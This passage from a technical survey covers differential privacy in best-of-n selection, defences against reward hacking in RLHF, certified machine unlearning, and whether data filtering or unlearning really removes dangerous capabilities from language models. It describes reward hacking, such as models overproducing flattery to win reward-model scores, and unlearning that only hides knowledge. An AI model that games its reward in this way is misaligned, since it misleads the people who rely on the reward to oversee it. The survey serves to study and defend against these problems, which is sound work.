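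A sensitivity this large also makes the unit the entire training set, so the guarantee holds even if someone replaces every comparison. It therefore limits the effect of anything the reward model could have learned. Under PrivBoN, a candidate with the highest possible score is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely to be chosen as one with the lowest, which is a factor of 1.65 at ε = 1. This guarantee would limit the effect of a bias that all raters share but, like randomised response, it would also weaken the effect of their correct judgements.

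Zhang and colleagues do derive a smaller sensitivity for reward models that are linear in fixed features and whose training data covers all directions of the feature space. Under favourable conditions, with 1,000 features, 100,000 comparisons and σ = 0.25, their formula gives an ε of about 0.7 per answer for each rater's choice. The proof doesn't extend to reward models in which training adjusts every layer. A developer can avoid the problem by training the reward model privately, as Cho and Sun did.

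Jain and colleagues compare PrivBoN and PrivITP at equal noise, which is not the same as equal privacy. For one reward model with 16 candidates and δ = 0.01, their calculations give these costs per answer:

| Total noise σ | ε with PrivBoN | ε with PrivITP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

PrivITP would need about five times as much noise to match PrivBoN's ε, so its higher accuracy at equal noise doesn't show that it is the better private method. Its ε values in the first row are also too low. About half of the 47.5 comes from a formula for Gaussian noise that is proven only up to ε = 1. The formula gives an ε of 24 for the first step, but at that ε the true δ would be about 0.7 instead of 0.01.

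These privacy losses add up over a series of questions. PrivITP's loss on each question depends on how many candidates it examines before it accepts one, and it usually accepts one early. Jain and colleagues tested a method that deducts from the privacy budget only for the candidates examined. It answered about three times as many questions as deducting for the maximum of 16. But the total budget was ε = 50, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a set of answers by a factor of up to about 5 × 10²¹. Even that budget would last for at most about 13 answers at the privacy losses in the table.

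### Preventing reward hacking without privacy

PrivBoN is the same algorithm as an earlier method, soft best-of-n, whose users choose the temperature for quality alone. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents soft best-of-n as a defence against reward hacking and doesn't mention a privacy budget. The Gumbel noise is one way to draw from a softmax, and a program that calculated the probabilities and drew from them directly would give the same answers with the same privacy guarantee. The noise and the selection rule are easier to tell apart in PrivITP, because its developers can remove the noise and keep the rule, which usually raises accuracy.

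Other defences change the selection rule or the reward without using DP. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often their answers win pairwise comparisons. Under this measure, plain best-of-N is still open to hacking, but they prove that a simple variant is not. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reduces hacking on mathematics and image questions by calibrating the weights of an ensemble.

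Fu and colleagues limit the reward itself during reinforcement learning. They subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the result through a curve that levels off at 1, so that higher scores eventually bring almost no further benefit. In their main experiment, after adjustment for length, a model trained on the raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons against the version from before reinforcement learning, while a model trained with the limited reward won 70.8%.

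An information bottleneck instead restricts what the reward model can use. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each answer into an internal summary z. Training maximises

I(z; rater's choice) − β · I(z; answers),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict the choice, and the second removes the rest, such as accidental features of style. DP limits what an output reveals about each training record, whereas the bottleneck limits what the score can depend on in each answer.

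The summaries also help detect hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that the summaries of hacked answers were far from those of the model's answers before reinforcement learning. They penalise such outliers during training and use the share of outliers as a warning sign. However, if every rater overrates flattery, flattery helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck would keep it. The penalty would then help only if the summaries of flattering answers were also outliers.

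## How can the removal of training data from a model be certified?

Retraining a model from scratch without certain data removes that data completely, but it can take as much computation as the original training. Certified unlearning instead updates the existing model with less computation and proves that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. The proof uses the same inequality as differential privacy, with the example to be removed as the unit.

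Privacy law is the main reason for this research. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but it is less clear what a company must do about models it has already trained on that data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both the data of users who had closed their accounts and the models derived from it.

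### Comparing the result with a retrained model

Let S be the training data, U the forget set (the examples to remove) and R the retain set (everything else). Training on S with an algorithm A gives the model A(S). An unlearning algorithm takes this model, the forget set and any other information the developer has kept, and returns a new model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every S, U and set W of possible models,

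Pr[unlearned model ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ W] + δ,

and that the inequality also hold with the two models swapped. Exact retraining achieves ε = δ = 0.

New parameters can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal the removed data, so closeness alone is not enough to certify removal. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight depends on a single training example and is exactly zero without it. An update that shrinks this weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but the non-zero weight still shows that the example was in the training data.

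Sekhari and colleagues changed the comparison so that the retrained model also goes through the unlearning algorithm, with an empty forget set. The algorithm can then add the same noise in both cases, and the developer can use a noise-free model until someone requests a deletion. But an algorithm that always returned the same blank model would satisfy this definition with ε = 0, so a certificate is informative only when reported with the model's accuracy.

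A model trained with DP satisfies either definition without any update. A method can satisfy either definition without satisfying DP, because DP has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, before anyone knows which record will be deleted. The unlearning definitions compare two ways of producing a model for the same retain set, and the unlearning algorithm may examine both the forget set and the retain set. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by finding the most similar stored one. This classifier cannot satisfy DP, but deleting a stored example gives exactly the model that retraining would.

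### Training with DP from the start

A developer who trained a model with DP can respond to a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged. The certificate for deleting one example has the same ε as the training, and group privacy raises this to kε for k examples. To allow for 100 deletions with a total ε of 1, the developer has to train with ε = 0.01 per example, which takes roughly 100 times as much noise as training with ε = 1. This noise lowers the model's accuracy even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

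An advantage is that there is no second model to compare with the first. When a model is updated to delete a record, comparing the versions from before and after can expose that record, just as comparing the two average salaries exposed the new employee's pay. A certificate for the updated model doesn't rule this out, even if the update matches retraining exactly.

### Correcting the model with a Newton step

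Guo and colleagues instead estimate how far the removed example had moved the parameters and undo that movement. Ridge regression with one parameter shows how this works. Take three records, (x, y) = (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 8), and choose w to minimise

½ Σ (wx − y)² + ½w².

The last term pulls w towards zero. The minimum is at w = Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 30/15 = 2. Suppose someone now asks the developer to remove the record (3, 8).

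1. At w = 2, the slope of that record's loss is x(wx − y) = 3 × (6 − 8) = −6.
2. The curvature of the remaining loss is 1² + 2² + 1 = 6.
3. The Newton step adds the slope divided by the curvature, so the new parameter is 2 − 6/6 = 1.

Retraining on the other two records also gives 6/6 = 1. The loss is a parabola, and a Newton step finds the minimum of a parabola exactly, so this removal has ε = 0 and needs no noise. With d parameters, the slope becomes a vector and the curvature a d × d matrix called the Hessian, but the Newton step is still exact.

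For other convex losses, the curvature changes with w, so the Newton step gives a slightly different result from retraining. Suppose three of four people answer yes to a question, and a logistic regression with the same penalty estimates the probability of a yes as 1/(1 + e^−w). With all four answers, w is 0.5052. After one yes is removed, the Newton step gives 0.2844 and retraining gives 0.2865. Noise has to hide only this difference of 0.002, which is about 1% of the 0.219 change in w from retraining.

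Guo and colleagues add the noise during training, as a random linear term b·w in the loss. After a Newton step, the leftover error appears as a slope that isn't quite zero. An observer who doesn't know b can't tell whether the slope comes from the error or from b. If each entry of b is normal with standard deviation σ, the certificate holds while the length of the leftover slope is at most

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

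The algorithm computes an upper bound on the remaining gradient after each removal and adds these bounds up. When the total exceeds the budget, it retrains the model from scratch.

One test of the method used a million photographs of scenes and a linear classifier that took its features from an image network trained on other data. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the classifier could support more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. Removing unusual examples used up more of the budget. In a test with handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s were the hardest to remove.

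When no public network is available, a developer can train the feature layers with DP and use Newton steps only for the last layer. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the two parts. On photographs of house numbers, with ε of about 0.1 for ten removals, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with DP.

### How many examples can be removed

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of examples an algorithm can remove, no matter which ones people choose, while keeping expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible.

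Even exact retraining can lose accuracy when too much data is deleted. Suppose a developer estimates a coin's bias from 10,000 flips, of which 5,000 were heads, and then has to delete 1,000 of the heads. Retraining gives 4,000/9,000, or 44%, which is correct for the remaining data but a worse estimate if the coin is fair. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, for some learning problems, no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data and stay accurate.

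Noise lowers the capacity further. Removing m of n examples changes the best parameters by an amount of the order of m/n, and a DP-trained model has to hide this whole change. A Newton step leaves an error of the order of only m²/n². As in DP-SGD, the length of the noise grows with √d. It stays small enough if

- √d · m/n is small for DP, which allows about n/√d deletions, or
- √d · m²/n² is small for the Newton step, which allows about n/d^(1/4).

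With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, DP can handle 10,000 deletions and the Newton step 100,000. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for DP-based methods.

Sekhari and colleagues' version needs only the forget set and the Hessian stored after training at the time of deletion, not the retained data. The Hessian has 100 million entries for a model with 10,000 parameters and would have 10¹⁸ for one with a billion. The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

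### Fine-tuning a neural network with noise

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a certificate that makes no assumption about the loss. One version of their method works as follows:

1. If the original model's parameter vector is longer than a limit C₀, shorten it to C₀.
2. Calculate a gradient on the retain set and clip it to length C₁, as in DP-SGD.
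3. Take a step of size γ and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
4. Repeat the last two steps T times.
5. Continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, without noise or clipping.

The last step is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the certificate. To prove the certificate, Koloskova and colleagues compare a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a model trained without the forget set. After the first step, the two are at most 2C₀ apart. Both then use the same retained data, and clipping ensures that each update moves them apart by at most another 2γC₁. They prove that the noise is sufficient if

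σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

Taking more steps spreads the noise across more updates but gives the two runs more time to diverge, so the noise per step is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁).

They tested networks with about 4,000 parameters on handwritten digits and about 20,000 on CIFAR-10, and removed a random 10% of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. Reaching 50% accuracy took their method 23 passes and retraining 30.

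They also attached a small trainable network to ResNet-18, a public image model that they kept frozen. It reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, it reached 60% after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A DP-trained network that allowed for the same deletions never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

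The formula for σ doesn't include the number of removed examples. The noise is enough to hide the entire starting model, which is far more than the influence of the forget set. This also limits the benefit of starting from the original model. If the method nearly always reaches 40% accuracy within 10 passes, the same inequality implies that it would do so at least 37% of the time (1/e) if it started from a model with all parameters set to zero.

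Koloskova and colleagues believe that the noisy model keeps useful information from the original. But in a run they describe in detail, each of the 30 steps added noise and halved the existing parameters, leaving them at about a billionth of their original size. Accuracy dropped to almost zero and then recovered in about one pass over the data. Much of the saving over retraining may therefore come from a better random starting point. Comparing the method with a noisy run that starts from zero would test this.

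Larger networks are harder because the length of the noise grows with √d, which Koloskova and colleagues name as a main limitation.

### Fitting the noise to the retained data

A certificate has to hide only what the developer removed, so it can often use less noise than DP. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, define the retain sensitivity of a quantity f as the most that adding up to m examples to the actual retain set could change it:

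RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m examples.

Suppose a company has 1,001 retained salaries between $0 and $1 million. The median is $50,000, and the salaries on either side of it are $49,900 and $50,100. Adding a salary of any size would move the median by at most $50. DP must also allow for a dataset in which 501 people earn nothing and 500 earn $1 million, where adding a salary of $1 million would move the median by $500,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian mechanism needs noise with a standard deviation of about $240 for the certificate and about $2.4 million for DP.

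DP can't use the smaller figure because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could reveal which of two neighbouring datasets the company had. In unlearning, the updated and retrained models have the same retain set, so both get the same amount of noise. But the noise level can reveal information about the people who stay, such as how closely their salaries cluster around the median. Heinzler and colleagues acknowledge that certified unlearning need not protect the retained records.

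The same idea improves the Newton step. Its worst-case error is proportional to 1/λ³, where λ is the smallest curvature the loss could have for any dataset. If the loss on the actual retain set has a minimum curvature ten times as large, the noise can be 1,000 times smaller. Heinzler and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits compressed to between 15 and 50 features. When the penalty that pulls parameters towards zero was weak, worst-case noise made the predictions nearly random, while noise fitted to the retained data gave nearly the same accuracy as retraining. They do not establish how to calculate retain sensitivity efficiently for large models.

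### When the retained data are no longer available

Retain sensitivity and noisy fine-tuning both require the retained data, which the developer may have deleted or never owned. In general, the model and the forget set alone aren't enough. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the datasets {4, 5, 6} and {0, 5, 6} both have a median of 5. Deleting the 6 changes the medians to 4.5 and 2.5, and no algorithm given only the original median and the deleted value can determine which new median is correct.

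Radić and colleagues also prove lower bounds on how much a model must memorise about its training data to handle arbitrary deletions this way. A model designed for easy removal may therefore have to store more information about people than an ordinary one.

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses similar data from another source to estimate the Hessian for a Newton step. The method adds more noise the further the substitute data are from the original in total variation distance. The proof assumes the developer knows this distance exactly, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the certificate is invalid.

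### Requests made after seeing the model

Most early proofs assumed that deletion requests don't depend on the published model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta and colleagues, 2021) was the first to study sequences of requests that do depend on it. In a talk on the paper, Jung and Neel (2021) give the example of people who ask for deletion because they dislike what the model reveals about them.

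Deletion requests that depend on the published models can invalidate a proof that relies on random choices made during training. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 records at random into ten groups of 100 and trains a separate model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one model. If the published models reveal who is in the third group, all 100 of its members might ask for deletion, leaving the group empty. Retraining from scratch would divide the remaining 900 records among all ten groups, so an empty group would be a clear sign of deletion.

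Gupta and colleagues use DP to hide these random choices. The argument resembles the one for adaptive data analysis, with the group assignments in place of the sampled records and the people making requests in place of the analyst. If what the developer publishes is differentially private with respect to the assignments, the requests can depend only slightly on those assignments. A guarantee for requests fixed in advance then also holds for adaptive requests, with somewhat weaker bounds. In the example, the developer could add noise when combining the ten models' predictions and publish only the result.

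Methods don't need this protection if they use no randomness or draw it only after the deletion request. The exact Newton step for ridge regression is therefore safe, as is Sekhari and colleagues' version for a single batch of deletions. Guo and colleagues draw their random term b during training, so their certificate doesn't automatically cover adaptive requests.

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) derives the adaptive guarantee from history independence, which requires a system's state to depend almost entirely on its current data rather than on how the data got there. If history independence holds with parameter ε, adaptive unlearning holds with parameter 3ε.

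*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) argues that even exact retraining can leave traces of a deleted record when deletion requests are adaptive, meaning that they depend on earlier models. Suppose the first model reveals whether Mary smokes. Someone who controls two other records deletes the first if she does and the second if she doesn't. Mary then has her own record deleted, and the developer retrains the model without it. The new model may reveal which of the other two records remains, and therefore whether Mary smokes.

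Chourasia and Shah show that this kind of leak can happen even under Gupta and colleagues' guarantee. Hiding the algorithm's random choices doesn't prevent it, because the information is now in the retained data. They conclude that protecting deleted records from adaptive requests requires privacy for the existing records too, so that nobody can learn about Mary from the first model and copy the information elsewhere.

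*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) describes algorithms that handle a series of deletion requests with gradient steps and add noise to each published model. Some of these algorithms keep a secret internal state that the deletion guarantee doesn't cover. Information about a deleted record can remain there and affect later models.

### Certificates for language models

Training with DP can certify removal for much larger models than Newton steps or noisy fine-tuning can. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, and its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 also certifies the removal of any one piece of training text without changing the model. The certificate quickly weakens as more pieces are removed, because the group privacy bound grows with their number.

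Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, claim guaranteed unlearning for two larger language models, Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B. Their procedure has three stages:

1. They train a base model on all the data under some form of DP, and keep it.
2. They fine-tune a copy on the unprotected data and release it.
3. After a deletion request, they discard the released model, return to the base model and fine-tune it on the unprotected retain set.

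The removable data were 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Al Mahmud and colleagues removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs (40, 200 or 400). They argue that the third stage is post-processing of the base model, and that the resulting model therefore keeps the base model's guarantee for the forget set.

For Phi, they trained one version of the base model using DP-SGD with ε = 1. The argument is then correct for a single pair and meets Sekhari and colleagues' definition. For 40 pairs, however, group privacy gives ε = 40, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, so none of the forget sets they tested has a meaningful certificate. A total ε of 1 for 40 pairs would require ε = 0.025 per pair.

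DP-SGD was too computationally demanding for Llama2 on the available hardware, so the Llama2 experiment protected the training text instead. This method replaces noun phrases with randomly chosen words of similar meaning and leaves the other words unchanged. The rewritten pair stays in the training data. That may hide the content of the original phrases, but it doesn't make the model close to one that was never trained on the pair, so the Llama2 result doesn't meet the definition even for one deletion.

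The table compares these results with those for smaller models. The language models' scores combine several measures of how well they answer questions they should still be able to answer.

| Part trained on removable data | Removed | ε for all removals | Accuracy or score | Cost | Cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for scenes (Guo and colleagues) | over 10,000 images, in sequence | 1 | 83.3%, against 88.6% without support for removal | 0.48 seconds per removal | 124 seconds |
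| Network with 20,000 parameters, CIFAR-10 (Koloskova and colleagues) | 10% of images | 1 | 50%, the target for both methods | 23 passes | 30 passes |
| Phi-1.5B with DP-SGD (Al Mahmud and colleagues) | 200 pairs | 200 | 0.51, against 0.54 for retraining | 5 passes | 10 passes |
| Llama2-7B with rewritten text (Al Mahmud and colleagues) | 200 pairs | no certificate | 0.53, against 0.57 for retraining | 3 passes | 6 passes |

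Al Mahmud and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the unlearned models with retrained ones. For Phi with 200 pairs removed, the test found no significant difference between the two models' answers about the forgotten authors. This is evidence of forgetting, but it does not prove that there is no difference.

The base model may have learned little from the pairs. Phi's protected base model scored 0.42 for reproducing the answers, lower than the 0.45 it scored before training on any of the pairs. With DP-SGD, the final results were also nearly the same for every ε from 0.5 to 100. These results suggest a simpler alternative, fine-tuning the public Phi model on the retained pairs for five passes. If that worked equally well, it would take the same amount of compute and remove the other pairs exactly.

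*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026), a later paper by three of the four DP2Unlearning authors, distinguishes this approach from certified unlearning and presents it as a way to protect data before training. The paper argues that the GDPR requires only that personal data become anonymous, not that its influence on the model disappear. Under that standard, a developer could replace DP with another guarantee, such as a limit of 1/k on the chance that an intruder links a record to the right person.

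Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also cite the objection that different datasets can produce the same parameters, so a model's parameters alone can't show that the developer removed anything. A certificate is a proof about the unlearning procedure, so an outsider who relies on it must also trust that the developer followed that procedure.

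## Does certified removal of data show that a model has lost a capability?

Certified removal shows that a model has lost a capability only if separate evidence shows that a model trained without the data would lack it. The certificate compares the updated model with one retrained without the removed data. If the retrained model would still have a dangerous capability, because it learned it from other documents or worked it out from harmless ones, the updated model probably has it too.

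Suppose that 95% of models retrained without the forget set would have the capability. The probability that the updated model lacks it is then at most e^ε × 5% + δ. At ε = 1 and negligible δ, that is 14%, so the updated model has the capability with probability at least 86%. A smaller ε raises this lower bound toward 95%. If instead 1% of retrained models would have the capability, the updated model has it with probability at most 2.7%.

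VaultGemma is an extreme example of certified removal leaving a capability intact. Google trained this language model with differential privacy, so the company could certify the removal of each biology text in turn without changing the model or reducing its knowledge of biology.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs. CommonCanvas, for example, is an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him recognisably because people had shared their own photographs from places such as Disney World. Dangerous knowledge can also remain after data are removed. Bogen and colleagues note that formulas for toxic molecules can follow from high-school chemistry,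 and that few developers would want to remove all of that chemistry.

How often this happens is an empirical question. Several groups have trained a model without the data, which is the reference model that a certificate would use.

### Models that never saw the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts on dual-use biology, which can be used for both medicine and weapons. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

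The test covers harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data scored at about chance. On general knowledge, they did as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

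The filtered models also resisted further training on the removed topic, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable texts could undo the filter for less than $100 of compute. Collecting the texts may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the research datasets and tests they drew on.

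The filter did not help when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The models could still read and apply facts given to them, so a model with a search tool might regain much of what the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens from all documents, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.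 Medical passages in documents about other subjects probably account for much of the difference. A perfect certificate that the medical documents had been removed would guarantee only the first, much weaker result.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text, without any viral proteins. These models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and the gap was widest for the largest models. Still, as the filtered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they improved at this task 36% as much as the unfiltered models did (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). They must have inferred this much from the proteins of other organisms. Training them on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in compute.

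Filtering was less effective for image generators. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on image collections with different shares of violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to provoke unsafe output.

| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
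| 1.2% unsafe, the original collection | 20.6% |
| None flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real instead of synthetic images, none flagged | 23.1% |

The classifiers probably missed some unsafe images, but Friedrich and colleagues found too few to explain these rates. Part of the problem came from the ready-made component that interprets the prompt. Replacing it with one trained for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the model's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, which even a complete list of unsafe training images would not cover.

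O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise scientific facts than on propensities because the facts come from a small set of documents. A model that is not trained on those documents does not learn the facts. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but also lists niche scientific topics among the cases where filtering has not given lasting protection.

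### What a certificate could add

If a filtered model lacks a capability, certified removal would give a developer nearly the same result without retraining. Because the guarantee survives post-processing, it would also cover anything people later did with the model, even training it on the removed texts. A certified version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would therefore resist further training about as well as the filtered one. It would also fail as the filtered model does when the prompt contains the information.

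No one has produced such a certificate for a model and forget set that large. Existing certificates cover either small networks or very few deletions. Several assumptions behind certified unlearning also fit dangerous knowledge poorly.

### Listing the forget set

A person who asks a company to delete personal data can often identify the records, but nobody has a list of all the texts that teach a model a dangerous skill. Developers have to find these texts with blocklists and classifiers, which make mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that whether a text is harmful can depend on its context.

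Rathi and Radford tested how much a classifier's mistakes affect filtering by randomly flipping some of its labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of a subject during training, but the documents its filter misses also stay in the ordinary training data.

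A more accurate classifier would not fully solve this, because it identifies texts that contain the knowledge, and others may also contribute to the capability. GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the trend could reverse at larger sizes.

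### Removing many related texts

The research collection that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their blocklist has 24,453 documents. For a model trained with ε = 2 per document, group privacy gives ε = 48,906 for removing all of them, which is no protection. Reducing the ε for the whole collection to 1 would require an ε of about 0.00004 per document.

Training with enough noise to hide what 24,453 biology documents teach would also hide what any other 24,453 documents teach, including those on law or cooking. DP applies to every group of records of a given size, so it can't single out biology. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI model disgorgement* that practitioners sometimes mistake DP for a uniform protection against every problem with training data.

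Methods that correct a finished model don't depend on group privacy, but they are less accurate when the deleted examples resemble each other. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people answer yes to a question, and a logistic regression with the same penalty as before estimates the probability of a yes as 1/(1 + e^−w). With all the answers, w is 0. Then 400 people withdraw. If half of them had said yes, both retraining and a Newton step leave w at 0. If all 400 had said yes, retraining gives −1.59 but the Newton step gives only −1.32, so the estimated probability is 21% instead of 17%. The noise then has to hide a gap of 0.27, although the number of deletions is the same.

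Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem in neural networks. Deletion requests often cluster, for example when people in one country gain a new privacy right or when many people want the same sensitive category removed. The remaining data therefore have a different distribution from the original data. In tests on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an existing Newton method fell further below that of retraining as the distribution shift grew. A safety developer who deliberately removes an entire subject also causes a large shift.

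Guo and Cao call earlier guarantees largely ineffective under such shifts. For convex losses, those guarantees remain valid because their proofs cover any choice of deleted examples, but the extra noise they require makes the model less accurate. Guo and Cao's method takes several smaller Newton steps, each within a region where the approximation is reliable. In the example above, a second step would already bring w to −1.57. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the gradient can change within each region, which the method estimates numerically in practice. If the estimate is too low, the certificate may not hold.

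Newton methods also need a convex loss, at least near the current parameters, so researchers applying them to neural networks add a strong penalty to make the loss behave as if it were convex. Achille and colleagues conclude that for complex models, developers have to measure by experiment how well removal worked.

### What the finished weights can show

You can't verify a removal certificate by inspecting the released model's weights. The certificate compares two probability distributions over possible models, and the developer releases only one model, so this would be like judging whether a coin is fair from a single toss.

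*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys proposed methods for verifying removal. Behavioural methods examine how a model responds to inputs, and parametric methods examine its parameters or quantities derived from them. There is no standard procedure, and a model can pass one check while failing another, so a company could report only the checks its model passed. The survey also describes ways a dishonest company could keep the influence of the data and still pass.

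Many behavioural checks use membership inference, an attempt to tell from a model's responses whether a given record was in its training data. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, say that nobody has yet made this work well on large language models.

Poor performance on the removed examples isn't evidence of removal. Achille and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. After it forgets one photograph of a dog, it should normally still call the animal a dog, because a model never trained on the photograph would do so. A wrong answer may even draw attention to the deleted photograph.

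For safety, a developer usually wants the model to fail at the dangerous task, whether or not a model retrained without the data would also fail. Developers can test for this failure using the finished weights, which they can't do for removal, but a model that fails at the task in today's tests may succeed when someone finds a better way to prompt or train it.

### Suppressing the capability directly

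Most unlearning methods for language models try to remove a capability but offer no certificate. They train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted knowledge while keeping its other abilities. One common approach scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text. Another raises the model's prediction error on such text, which can easily damage unrelated knowledge.

Barez and colleagues argue that these methods usually hide a capability instead of removing it. Further training often restores it quickly, sometimes even when the training text is unrelated. A model may also rebuild a removed skill from its remaining knowledge, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a cyberattack. Removing too much is also risky, because a model with no knowledge of security flaws can't detect them in the code it writes.

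O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles internal activity in this way.

| Test | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions on the topic | Poor answers | Poor answers |
| After further training on unrelated text | Still poor | Knowledge soon returns |
| After further training on the topic | Resists much longer | Knowledge returns early |
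| With the answer in the prompt | Good answers | Poor answers |
| With further training and the answer in the prompt | Good answers | Good answers |

The ordinary test did not distinguish the filtered models from those with circuit breaking. Only the filtered models actually lacked knowledge of the topic, but they could still use information they had just read, which circuit breaking prevented. Combining the two methods gave the best overall protection but still failed the last test.

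The advantage of filtering over suppression can be smaller. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing an unlearning method took two-thirds as much text as undoing document filtering, but only one-thirteenth as much as undoing token removal. How completely the developer removes the subject seems to matter as much as whether they remove it before or after training.

### When the harm lies in particular records

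Certified removal suits problems caused by specific records. Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because the task is to remove identifiable data rather than to control a broad capability. If a law requires a company to stop using someone's medical record, the company can reasonably comply by producing a model statistically close to one trained without the record. Bogen and colleagues say developers may also need to remove intimate images that people never agreed to share, whatever else the model can produce.

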